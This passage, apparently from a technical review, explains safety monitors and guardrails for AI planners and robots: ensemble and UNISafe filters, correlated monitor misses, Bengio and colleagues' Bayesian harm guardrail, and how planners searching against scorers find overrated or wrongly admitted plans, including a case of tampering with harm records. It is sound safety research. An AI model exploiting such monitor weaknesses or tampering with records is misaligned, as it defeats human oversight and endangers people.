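Kwon and colleagues tested the monitor in five simulated environments. In a dark room where the agent can't see the goal or the hazards, average cost fell from 1.66 to 0.87 and average return rose from 0.62 to 0.90. Cost and return also improved for a simulated four-legged robot. In two navigation tasks, cost was higher in the first attempts and lower later. For a simulated running cheetah, cost fell by 81% but return fell by 39%, which Kwon and colleagues think may be due to poor predictions in that environment.

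These results compare the whole monitor with no monitor, so they don't show how much the pessimism contributed. To isolate its effect, Kwon and colleagues checked how often a predicted cost was at least as high as the cost of the next step plus the predicted cost of the lowest-cost continuation. Using the highest prediction instead of the average raised the share of predictions that passed in three environments, most clearly in one of the navigation tasks, where it rose from 79% to 90%. The share fell slightly in the other two. Pessimism doesn't reliably raise the share because it also raises the predicted cost of the continuation.

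Ensembles can also fail when they would be most useful to a monitor. Later sections show that they can underestimate the error on proposals a planner selects, and that their uncertainty estimates can stay low when conditions change.

### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

The latent safety filter described in the previous section has a weakness that an ensemble might repair. If a hazard was missing from its world model's training data, the model can wrongly predict a safe outcome. Seo and colleagues give the example of a simulated car that drives towards a region missing from the training data. As soon as the car entered this region in the model's prediction, the model moved it to a safe place elsewhere. A filter that checked only the predicted state would not detect this error.

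Their method, UNISafe, therefore measures how unfamiliar the step is, meaning the combination of the current state and the action. A separate ensemble of five networks (ten for the car) predicts the next latent state, and each network gives an average and a variance. The measure of disagreement is

u = H(average of the predicted distributions) − average of H(each predicted distribution)

where H is a form of entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The first term contains all of the spread, and the second contains the part that the networks themselves attribute to chance.

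Suppose two networks' average predictions for a block's position are 2 centimetres apart. If each predicts a standard deviation of 0.5 centimetres, u is 0.68, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two equally precise networks. If each predicts a standard deviation of 4 centimetres, u is 0.03, because 2 centimetres is small compared with how much both networks predict the block's position will vary. The variance of the two averages is the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

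Seo and colleagues then count a very unfamiliar step as a failure. If ℓ is the learned margin, which is negative for known failures such as a toppled block, the new margin is

min{ℓ, κ(ε − u)}

where ε is the largest acceptable disagreement and κ is a positive scaling factor. With κ = 1 and ε = 0.5, a step with a disagreement of 0.7 has a margin of at most −0.2, however safe the predicted state looks. The filter computes its safety value from this margin in the way described earlier, so it looks ahead. It can steer the robot away from unfamiliar territory several steps before reaching it, as it would from a collision.

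#### Results in simulation

In one test, a simulated car had to avoid a circular obstacle. The training data consisted of 1,000 careful drives that stayed clear of danger and 50 random ones. The original filter classified 30% of the unsafe states as safe, while UNISafe misclassified 5%. From 181 difficult but safe starting positions, the car avoided a collision 63% of the time with the original filter's safety policy and 82% with UNISafe's. Over all starting positions, the two policies avoided collisions about equally often (98% and 97%).

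UNISafe had a larger advantage over the original filter when the training data contained less information about failure. Without any random drives, the original filter's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe states) was 50%, no better than guessing, while UNISafe reached 84%. With 1,000 random drives, both reached 97%.

In a harder test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block landed on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues compared several filters from 1,000 random starting positions, including one that used only the variance of the networks' average predictions:

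| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Unfamiliar steps only, trained on successes | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| Known failures and variance of the averages | 54% | 18% | 28% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |

The filter based on the variance of the averages failed slightly less often than UNISafe, but the 2-point difference could easily be noise. A much clearer drawback was that it left 28% of attempts unfinished. Seo and colleagues attribute this to its failure to separate ignorance from chance, which made it too cautious. The filter trained only on successes failed more often than UNISafe, so a measure of unfamiliarity doesn't replace a risk estimate. Wang's arena experiment also suggests this, since collisions rose when ensemble disagreement replaced a risk term.

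UNISafe's caution also leaves more attempts unfinished. It intervened about 38% of the time, compared with 7% for the filter that considered only known failures. With a planner trained to imitate recorded behaviour, UNISafe reduced failures from 44% to 15%, but unfinished attempts rose from 4% to 28%, so safe successes rose only from 52% to 57%.

Seo and colleagues also used the same kind of disagreement as a cost instead of a limit. They trained a planner on recorded data with a reward of

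predicted reward − 0.5 × u

and it failed in 63% of attempts. Adding the UNISafe filter to this planner reduced failures to 26%, though a third of the attempts remained unfinished. At least at this weight, the penalty alone was not enough to keep the planner safe.

#### Results on a real robot

For the hardware test, Seo and colleagues recorded 720 attempts by a robot arm at Jenga, 90 of which failed. They then replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower, letting each filter override them. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and in 82% with the original filter, even though they had given the original filter a stricter threshold to make the comparison fairer.

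The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but the test measures only whether a filter can stop movements already known to be bad. A filter that kept the arm away from the tower would also have scored well. Seo and colleagues also show that a person steering the arm could still tilt and pull out blocks with UNISafe running, but they give no success rate.

The fallback can also lead the robot into unfamiliar situations, so the paper describes a rule that halts the robot if the fallback's next step also exceeds the disagreement limit. In the demonstrations, the filter still worked when the target block was a different colour, and the robot halted when the scene looked very different from the training images.

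Low disagreement among the ensemble's members doesn't guarantee a correct prediction. The members all learn from the same recordings, so they can all be wrong in the same way. The ensemble is also separate from the world model whose errors it is supposed to reveal.

### Errors that monitors share

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful proposals, and a proposal goes ahead only if both approve it. If their misses are independent, both miss a harmful proposal in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases. In general, for miss rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between the misses,

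P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

With ρ = 0.5, this gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%. The second monitor misses 55% of the harmful proposals that the first one misses, so adding it reduces misses by 45%, compared with 90% when ρ = 0.

| Correlation between misses | Harmful proposals that pass both monitors |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10.0% |

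Even a correlation of 0.1 almost doubles the misses. The correlations between language models mentioned earlier can't go straight into this formula, because they describe the size of numerical errors, not misses, but they suggest that independence is a poor default assumption.

Two monitors with correlated errors block fewer harmless proposals than two with independent errors, but they also prevent less harm. If each monitor blocks 1% of harmless proposals and either can veto, together they block about 2% when their false alarms are independent and about 1.5% when the correlation is 0.5.

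Shared errors also distort the disagreement within an ensemble. If each model's error has an average of zero and a variance of σ², and the errors of any two models correlate at ρ, then on average

variance among the models = (1 − ρ)σ²

variance of the error of their average = (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)σ²

where K is the number of models. With five models and ρ = 0.9, these are 0.1σ² and 0.92σ². The typical error is then about three times as large as the disagreement suggests. More models would hardly help, since the part of the error that they share doesn't average out.

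A designer can measure the overlap between two monitors by running both on the same harmful proposals and counting how many both miss. With 200 proposals and miss rates of 10%, the designer would expect about 2 joint misses if the misses were independent and 11 if they had a correlation of 0.5. The result can change which monitor is worth adding. A second monitor that misses 20% of harmful proposals, but independently of the first, would reduce joint misses to 2% of proposals, while one that misses 10% with a correlation of 0.5 would reduce them only to 5.5%.

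## Bayesian estimates of the probability of harm

The networks in an ensemble are a small sample of the models that fit the training data, and they can all miss the same hazard. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more thorough method. A predictor weights competing theories of how the world works by how well each explains the observations so far. The monitor blocks a proposed action if any theory that is still plausible gives it too high a probability of harm.

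A monitor that considers several theories is like a committee whose members each hold a different one. One member's theory is correct, but no one knows which. If all the theories fit the data equally well, the highest probability of harm given by any member is at least as high as the correct member's. In practice some theories fit better than others, so the monitor needs a rule for which ones to consider.

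The method is now part of a larger research programme. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", a predictor trained to explain observations and estimate probabilities, with no goals of its own. It would help human scientists, serve as a guardrail that checks the actions of AI agents, and help researchers build more capable AI safely. Yoshua Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop it, according to Time's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that attaches to existing models.

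### Two theories about a ramp

After the first snowfall, the delivery robot's planner proposes rolling down a ramp. One theory is that the snow is firm, which gives a 0.001 probability of an accident. The other is that there is ice underneath, which gives 0.4. The predictor assigns them weights of 0.9 and 0.1, its probabilities that each is correct. The average probability of harm is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.4 ≈ 0.041,

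so a monitor that uses the average and a limit of 0.05 allows the descent. A monitor that uses the most cautious plausible theory gets 0.4 and blocks it.

If the weights are accurate, 0.041 is the right probability of an accident for a single descent. But the ramp is either icy or not, so a company that sent a hundred robots down it should expect either almost no accidents or about forty, rather than the average of about four. The cautious rule limits the risk under whichever theory is true, as long as the true theory is among those it considers.

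New observations change the weights according to Bayes' rule:

new weight ∝ old weight × probability the theory gave to the observation

Suppose the robot tests the ramp with one wheel, which slips with probability 0.1 on firm snow and 0.8 on ice. If it doesn't slip, the weight of the ice theory falls from 0.1 to 0.024, and the average harm probability falls to about 0.011. The cautious estimate stays at 0.4 as long as the ice theory counts as plausible. Bengio and colleagues give two definitions of "plausible", one for independent data and one for dependent data.

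### The bound for independent data

The first definition assumes that observations are independent draws from the same distribution, and that the true theory belongs to a countable set of distinct theories and has a starting weight above zero. The true theory's weight then approaches 1 as data accumulate. The monitor picks the theory with the highest product of weight and harm probability, and uses that theory's harm probability as its estimate. After enough observations, this estimate is never below the true probability of harm.

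The proof relies on the true theory eventually having the largest weight. From then on, the theory that the monitor picks has no more weight than the true theory, but its weight times its harm probability is at least as high. Its harm probability must therefore be at least as high too.

For the ramp, the products are 0.0009 for firm snow and 0.04 for ice, so the monitor picks ice and blocks the descent. It still picks ice after two wheel tests without a slip, but after a third it picks firm snow and allows the descent. On an icy ramp, the probability of passing all three tests is 0.2³ = 0.8%, and if that happened, the monitor would allow a descent with a 40% risk. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies only after N observations. However, the theorem doesn't give a value for N, so the monitor can't check whether the bound already holds.

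### The bound for dependent data

A robot's observations depend on where it has chosen to go, so they are rarely independent, and the weight of the true theory may therefore never approach 1. Bengio and colleagues use a weaker result. With probability at least 1 − δ, this weight never falls below δ times its starting value. If the weight starts at 0.1, the chance that it ever drops below 0.005 is at most 5%.

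The monitor ranks the theories by weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the starting weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true probability of harm ≤ highest harm probability among the kept theories

at all times and for every action. Unlike the first bound, this one holds from the first observation.

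If the ramp is icy, a 95% guarantee requires α below 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. With α = 0.004, the monitor drops the ice theory only after three tests without a slip. With α = 0.05, it would drop the theory after one, even though 20% of tests on ice pass without a slip. A smaller α therefore protects better against misleading test results, but the monitor also blocks harmless actions for longer.

### The exploding bandit

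Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated bandit, a task in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. Each of the ten options has a random list of ten features, each present or absent. A hidden list determines which features count toward the reward, and an option's average reward is the number of those features it has. The reward varies randomly around this average, with a standard deviation of 1. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible hidden lists. Each list is a theory, and all the theories start with equal weight.

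If a reward exceeds a certain threshold, the bandit explodes and the attempt ends. The threshold is about as high as the average reward of a typical best option, so an agent that seeks high rewards also risks explosions. This represents cases where profit conflicts with safety. An attempt lasts at most 25 choices and ends early if the guardrail rejects every option. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 attempts for each guardrail with several limits on the probability of harm:

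| Guardrail | Estimate of harm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True theory | Probability under the real hidden list | Almost no explosions at low limits, many at a limit of 0.1 |
| Average | Weighted average over all theories | No explosions at low limits, many at higher ones |
| Independent-data rule | Theory with the highest product | Very cautious, although its assumptions don't hold here |
| Dependent-data rule, α near 0 | Highest probability among many theories | Few explosions, but it rejects almost everything and earns little reward |
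| Dependent-data rule, α near 1 | Highest probability among few theories | Rarely rejects anything, with frequent explosions |

Even the guardrail that was given the true theory failed at a limit of 0.1, because 25 choices that each carry a 10% risk lead to an explosion 93% of the time. At intermediate values of α, the dependent-data rule did about as well as the average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, and sometimes with fewer explosions and more reward. The experiment therefore gives no clear reason to prefer the cautious rule to the average.

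A 95% guarantee from the theorem also requires α to be below about 0.00005 here, because each theory starts with a weight of 1/1,024. With α near zero, the guardrail rejected almost everything. In a separate test without blocking, the estimates for larger values of α were at least as high as the true risk more often than the theorem guarantees. But they were usually too low for actions with a true risk of 0.5. The good overall figure came from less dangerous actions, where an overestimate matters least.

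### The 2026 guardrail

LawZero's main recent result is theoretical. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train the Scientist AI so that it doesn't acquire goals. Its training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so the predictor learns to explain what people say instead of imitating it. Training also never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers.

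The predictor directly approximates the weighted average over theories, so the 2026 guardrail doesn't look for the most cautious one. It compares the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), with and without the proposed output, and withholds the output if

log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld ≥ limit.

This rule depends on the relative increase in the odds of harm. If staying put has a risk of 0.001, descending the ramp at an average risk of 0.041 raises the log-odds by 3.75, and a limit of 1 would block it. The same limit would allow an action that raises the risk from 0.2 to 0.3, because the log-odds rise by 0.54, although this action adds more than twice as much risk as the ramp. Bengio and colleagues restrict the rule to situations where withholding an output is the conservative choice.

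They also bound the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, one whose use behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of harm above a limit for the whole system:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of untrained predictors with similar training error, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase this share. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated misjudgments. In their example, a chatbot could cause widespread mental harm only if the guardrail wrongly approved 10,000 risky replies. If 1% of predictors made each error and the errors were independent, only 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ of predictors would make all of them. They argue that C is small because training never favours predictors that cause harm.

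The theorem follows by simple algebra if C is finite, but researchers can't compute either factor directly in practice. Bengio and colleagues call the chatbot figures illustrative and don't assume independence in the theorem. However, the size of R depends heavily on independence. If one blind spot caused all 10,000 errors, the share would be 1%. Finding many dangerous predictors would refute a claim that R is small, but failing to find them would not prove the claim.

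The theorem covers only hidden goals in the predictor. It doesn't cover errors caused by too little data or computation, which are the main concern for a robot's risk estimator. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the paper as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them. In late July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the main components. LawZero also lists an experiment in which language models detected and located disturbances to their own internal activations. This is relevant to whether a model could detect that it is being trained, but it doesn't test how well a guardrail estimates harm.

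### When the true theory is missing

Both bounds from 2024 fail if the true theory isn't among those considered. Bengio and colleagues show this with a fair coin and a predictor that gives weight to only two theories, for example a 70% and a 30% chance of heads. Almost all the weight shifts to one theory, then to the other, and so on indefinitely. If only one theory implied that an action was safe, the monitor could keep changing its decision. When one available theory is closer to the truth than the rest, independent data will favour it, but it may still underestimate harm. If wet leaves under the snow made the risk on the ramp 0.6, the ice theory's 0.4 would be too low.

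The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues addresses this by allowing theories in the form of computer programs of any length, which can express every known scientific model. Longer programs get exponentially lower starting weights. Allowing so many theories makes it more plausible that the true one is included, but it also makes the 2024 bound for dependent data very demanding. If the true theory takes 100 bits to write down and starts with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 4 × 10⁻³². Almost any strange theory then counts as plausible until the data rule it out, and data can't rule out a theory that differs from the truth only about situations that haven't occurred yet.

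### Excessive blocking

The cautious rule can therefore block far too many actions. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still classify harmless actions as harmful, which the 2024 paper lists first among its open problems. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour, which would give the predictor evidence against such theories. They also hope to find bounds that need only partial theories, similar to the stories people tell about what could go wrong when they face a risky decision.

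For some policies, no amount of data or engineering can eliminate a guardrail's errors. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves this for language models that can produce any finite text. If no algorithm can decide whether an output violates a policy, a guardrail that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones. The proof doesn't show how often such errors occur in practice.

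### Limited computation

Nobody can calculate exact weights for every possible program. The 2024 paper suggests training a neural network to approximate them. But the monitor must also find the most cautious plausible theory before each action, and identifying the set of kept theories is much harder than estimating weights. If the search missed the ice theory, the estimated probability of harm for the ramp would fall from 0.4 to 0.001.

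The 2026 paper proposes safety margins to allow for approximation errors. If the estimate is within 0.02 of the exact average, a monitor with a limit of 0.05 should allow only actions with an estimated risk below 0.03, which excludes the ramp. According to the paper, however, estimates should be accurate for most questions but not all. A planner that searches for actions with low risk estimates may find the exceptions, as the next section explains.

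*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that a Scientist AI can't reliably block all harmful prompts to a more powerful system, and that an equally capable one would make the untrusted system unnecessary. Bengio has said that the guardrail must be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. An equally capable predictor might still be useful as a monitor, because it has no goals and something else has to propose and carry out the actions. But it would lose much of a monitor's usual advantage, which is that it can be simpler than the planner.

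### What counts as harm

The 2024 method treats harm as a yes-or-no event. Developers do not have to define harm exactly, but they need data that contain information about it, and Bengio and colleagues leave collecting such data to future work. If an instruction is ambiguous, the predictor can divide its weight among several readings. A reading with a weight of 0.04 can add at most 0.04 to the estimated risk under the averaging rule, but under the cautious rule it could block every action if almost everything counted as harm under that reading.

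Even clear data can support the wrong definition of harm. As long as every accident is recorded, the data fit the theories "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" equally well. An agent could then avoid recorded harm by tampering with the record. Bengio and colleagues reply that with a small enough α, the monitor will probably keep both theories until the record first fails. It could therefore block the first tampering attempt, provided the true theory counts tampering as harm.

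The 2026 paper leaves the definition of harm to the designers and concedes that a definition able to withstand optimization pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem. It argues that the definition needn't be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and the paper's analysis of the system. That reasoning holds for the claim about hidden goals, but the guardrail can still let through any harm that the definition omits.

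### Small risks that add up

Limiting the risk of each action doesn't cap the total risk. Suppose the 2026 guardrail allows any output that raises the log-odds of harm by less than 0.1, and a hundred outputs each raise them by almost that much. If the effects add up, the log-odds rise by nearly 10 and the odds increase about 22,000-fold, which turns a risk of one in a million into about 2%.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and require designers to check or assume that the total stays within the limit for the whole system. They suggest dividing that limit among the outputs or keeping a running total of the risk already taken. If a total limit of 1 were divided equally, each of the hundred outputs could raise the log-odds by at most 0.01. This works only if designers know how the effects of separate outputs combine, and the paper doesn't give a method for working that out.

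### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broader research programme. As Bengio and colleagues summarize it, a guaranteed safe system has a world model, a specification of unacceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks whether an action or policy violates the specification. The verifier should provide a quantitative guarantee, which may be probabilistic, whereas a learned risk estimator provides only a score.

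The Bayesian guardrail fits this scheme, with the weighted theories as the world model, the harm event as the specification, and the bound as the verifier. But the theorem guarantees the bound only if the calculation is exact. In practice, a trained network would supply the weights and probabilities, so the result would again be a learned estimate unless someone could also bound the network's errors.

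The shield for the hot-water tank described earlier is a small example of a verified bound. Its designers could prove that the tank won't overflow if the inflow stays within the assumed 2 litres a second. If the real pump delivered 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could raise the level to 102 litres, even though the proof was correct. A Bayesian guardrail could assign some probability to a higher flow rate and block the action, but only if its theories included that possibility.

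The shield's designers checked every level of the tank in advance, while Bengio and colleagues check each action as it comes up, because a general AI system could face far too many situations to examine beforehand. Engineers can measure a pump's flow rate, but nobody has a comparably reliable model of a street full of people. Bengio and colleagues consider it an open question whether the guaranteed-safe programme can succeed.

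## What happens when a planner searches against its monitor

The guardrails in the previous section should estimate harm accurately for most questions, but a planner that compares many plans and proposes the highest-scoring one tends to choose a plan that the scorer overrates. The damage depends on the kind of error and on how hard the planner searches.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a scorer rates n plans and the planner chooses the one with the highest score. Plan i has a true value vᵢ and a score Vᵢ = vᵢ + eᵢ, where the error eᵢ is zero on average for each plan. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the chosen plan's true value is still lower than its score on average.

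The proof is short. The highest score is at least as high as the score of the truly best plan, and the best plan's score equals its true value on average. The chosen plan's true value can't exceed that of the best plan. Therefore

E[highest score] ≥ value of the best plan ≥ E[true value of the chosen plan].

The gap disappears only if the errors never change which plan comes out on top.

Its size is easiest to calculate when all the plans are equally good, because the scores then differ only by their errors. Assume that the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If Φ(x) is the probability that one error lies below x, all n errors lie below x with probability Φ(x)ⁿ. The average of the largest error is then

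n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

where φ is the bell curve. The integral has no simple solution for large n, but Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a close approximation, (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴. It produces these values:

| Number of equally good plans | Average overestimate of the top-scored plan |
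|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

If the delivery robot's travel time estimates have a standard error of 2 minutes, the route that looks fastest among 100 equally fast ones will take about 5 minutes longer than predicted. The gap between actual and predicted time keeps growing as the planner compares more routes, but more and more slowly.

The curse is weaker when one plan is clearly better than the others. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three plans whose true values are evenly spaced. With a spacing of one standard deviation of the error, the average overestimate is 0.54, and the top-scored plan is the best one 73% of the time. With a spacing of three, these are 0.07 and 98%. A simulation error in the original paper had made the curse look much weaker, with an overestimate of 0.22 at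 a spacing of one.

Random errors alone don't make searching harmful. Suppose the errors and the true values of 100 plans both have a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of about 1.41, and the top score is on average 2.5 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5 above the mean. Half of the variance in the scores comes from real differences between plans, so the chosen plan is about 1.8 better than an average plan, half its apparent lead. It probably isn't the best of the 100. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* explains that the top scorer on one measure is rarely the top scorer on another unless the two are perfectly correlated.

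This suggests a correction, which Smith and Winkler also propose. It treats the score as evidence and moves it towards the value one would have expected without it:

corrected score = m + τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (V − m)

Here m is the average true value of such plans, τ is the standard deviation of their true values, and σ is the standard deviation of the error. In the example with 100 plans, the correction halves the gap between each plan's score and m. This doesn't change the order of the plans, so it affects a monitor that compares scores with a fixed limit but not a planner that only ranks them.

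Correcting the scores can change the ranking of plans if some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose true values average 5 with a standard deviation of 2. A plan that scores 12 with a standard error of 3 has a corrected score of 7.2, while a plan that scores 10 with a standard error of 0.5 has a corrected score of 9.7.

The correction requires knowing m, τ and σ, and *Info-Gap Theory and the Optimizer's Curse* (2025) identifies this requirement as the correction's main problem. A company that has run many similar tests can estimate these values from its records. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, do so for experiments at Meta, where the changes selected for launch often appear more effective than they are. A robotics team could use its past plans in the same way, as long as the scorer makes similar errors on new plans.

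### Regions that the scorer overrates

The calculation above assumes independent errors, but a learned scorer tends to make similar errors on similar plans. If its training data include no examples from one part of a robot's workspace, it may overrate every plan that sends the robot there.

Suppose all plans are equally good, but 1 in 100 passes through such a region, and the scorer overrates those plans by 5 in addition to the random errors. A sample of ten plans has only about a 10% chance of including one. A sample of 1,000 contains about ten, and the top-scored plan will almost certainly be among them. The scorer then overrates the chosen plan by about 6.5, instead of the 3.2 expected from random errors alone. A test on randomly drawn plans would show an average error of 0.05.

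A second, independent score would expose a random error, because chance is unlikely to inflate the same plan's score twice, but it would not expose a blind spot that both scorers share. A blind spot can also make a planner that searches thoroughly do worse than one that picks a plan at random, because the overrated plans may be worse than the others.

### Why a veto threshold is open to the same selection

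A monitor that accepts or rejects proposals without ranking them is still prone to overvaluing the ones it accepts. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) shows that people systematically overvalue uncertain options whenever they choose them because an estimate exceeds a positive threshold.

Suppose a monitor allows proposals with an estimated safety value above 0, every available proposal has a true safety value of −2, and the estimates have a standard error of 1. A single proposal then passes 2.3% of the time, and the monitor overrates passing proposals by 2.4 on average. If the planner can search 100 proposals and the errors are independent, it will find one that passes 90% of the time. Raising the threshold to 1 reduces a single proposal's chance of passing to 0.13%, but a search through 1,000 proposals still succeeds 74% of the time.

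A planner can favor plans that its monitor wrongly admits even if it never searches for high safety estimates. Suppose 90 of its 100 plans are safe and worth 8 each, and the other ten are dangerous shortcuts worth 10 each. The monitor admits every safe plan and misses each shortcut with an independent probability of 5%. If the planner chose at random among the admitted plans, it would take a shortcut about 0.5% of the time. Because it chooses the most valuable one, it takes a shortcut whenever the monitor admits at least one, which happens about 40% of the time, as in the earlier calculation for ten retries.

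The monitor's miss rate is the same in both cases. This pattern is probably common, because caution usually takes extra time and dangerous plans are therefore often the more valuable ones.

### An experiment with learned scorers

Bakshi and Bose measured how much simulated robots lose by searching against scores learned from human preferences. The "Goodhart" in their title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. Their main tasks used the running and hopping robots described earlier, and a robot arm that had to open a drawer, slide a plate and open a window.

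#### The planner

The planner started from a cloned policy, a network trained to imitate recorded behaviour. At every step, it added random noise to the cloned policy's plan to produce 256 variations, each 20 actions long. It scored them and gave each a weight

wᵢ ∝ exp(score of plan i / λ).

The planner then averaged the plans using these weights and carried out the first action of the averaged plan. The temperature λ determines how hard the planner searches. At λ = 3, which Bakshi and Bose call gentle search, a plan that scores 1 point higher than another gets 1.4 times the weight. At λ = 0.01, which they call hard search, it gets e¹⁰⁰ times the weight, so the highest-scoring plan usually determines the action.

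The scorers were small networks trained on up to 2,000 comparisons between clips. For the running and hopping robots, the comparisons came from crowd workers. For the arm, most came from a simulated labeller that agreed with the true ranking on 86–88% of pairs, and Bakshi and Bose labelled a few hundred pairs themselves.

The planner used the simulator itself to predict the outcome of each plan, so a poor world model could not cause any failure. As a further control, Bakshi and Bose ran the same search with a perfect scorer, which used the true reward. If hard search fails with the learned scorer but succeeds with the perfect one, the learned scorer caused the failure.

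#### Harder search, lower returns

The table shows the average true return over 10 or 20 runs:

| Task and labels | Cloned policy | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search with perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running, crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopping, crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 simulated labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
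| Plate, 500 simulated labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

Hard search did worse than both gentle search and the cloned policy with every learned scorer in the table. With the perfect scorer, it beat the cloned policy on every task except hopping. The hopping robot often fell before the end of the attempt, which can't be predicted from a plan of only 20 steps, so the learned scorer doesn't account for the whole loss on that task.

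The drawer results with human labels were the most extreme. The cloned policy opened the drawer in 10 of 10 runs, and gentle search opened it in 20 of 20. Hard search opened it in 0 of 20, even though the scorer matched 97% of the human judgements held out from training.

More labels helped in only one task. With 2,000 simulated labels, hard search became safe on the drawer task, with a return of 948, but it returned only 319 on the plate task. Human labels weren't always worse than simulated ones. On the plate task, hard search returned 1,066 with a scorer trained on 300 human labels and 499 with one trained on simulated labels for the same pairs.

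The effect also appeared with a learned world model, where hard search lowered the drawer return from 842 to 650, and with a scorer that judged camera images. The image scorer ranked held-out pairs about as well as the original scorer, but hard search against it opened the drawer in only 1 of 10 runs.

Bakshi and Bose also tested the kind of selection used by the robot verifiers described earlier, with the planner picking the highest-scoring of N noisy copies of the cloned policy's action. With a verifier trained on 500 pairs, choosing among 16 copies instead of using a single one lowered the return from 755 to 530 on the drawer task and from 878 to 375 on the plate task. With 2,000 training pairs, selection beat a single noisy copy for every N they tried.

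#### Why accurate labels gave a poor target

The person who labelled the 300 drawer pairs couldn't tell which clip was better in 55 of them. The scorer learned to score the clips in these pairs equally, although their true returns differed. To find out whether this mattered, Bakshi and Bose trained new scorers on the true rankings instead of the human labels. When they used all 300 pairs, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. The result was the same when they left out 55 random pairs, but the drawer never opened when they left out the 55 pairs the person couldn't judge.

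The difficult pairs therefore contained the information the planner needed. In one recorded run, the arm made a pulling movement about 10 centimetres short of the handle. In a short clip, such an attempt may look much like a successful grip. A labeller can skip the comparison without lowering the measured accuracy, but the planner has to choose between such attempts.

This also explains why accuracy on held-out pairs didn't reveal the problem. The scorer trained on 500 simulated drawer labels had a held-out accuracy of 0.88, but its scores for the planner's own proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true returns. For normally distributed scores, this means ordering about 52% of pairs correctly. Conversely, the hopping scorer's correlation with the true reward was only 0.08 on the labelled data but 0.66 on the planner's proposals. Held-out pairs include many comparisons between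 a good attempt and a poor one, whereas the proposals are variations on a single plan, and doing well on one kind of comparison evidently doesn't mean doing well on the other.

#### Two patterns of failure

After each run, Bakshi and Bose checked how the scorer rated what the robot had actually done. With simulated drawer labels, harder search raised this rating while the true return fell. The arm had moved to a corner of the workspace that the training data didn't cover and stayed there. They think the scorer overrates that region.

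On the plate, and on the drawer with human labels, the rating fell along with the true return. The planner kept choosing plans that looked good, but their advantage disappeared when it planned again at the next step. Bakshi and Bose interpret this as the optimizer's curse repeated at every step. A robot that carried out one chosen plan to the end would get a lower return than predicted, but one that keeps switching to the latest lucky plan may never complete any of them. They stress that these interpretations are not proven mechanisms.

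### How much gain a planner can guarantee

Bakshi and Bose also derived a limit on how much a planner can lose by trusting its scorer. The limit depends on how unevenly the scorer errs and how selective the planner is.

The error spread σₑ is the standard deviation of the scorer's error across the planner's proposals. An error that is the same for all of them doesn't count, because it doesn't affect the choice. The distance moved, s, measures how far the planner's weights depart from equal weighting:

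s = √(average of (wᵢ − 1)²)

where the weights average 1. A plain average of all the proposals has s = 0. Choosing one proposal out of N gives s = √(N − 1), or about 16 for 256 proposals. The bound is

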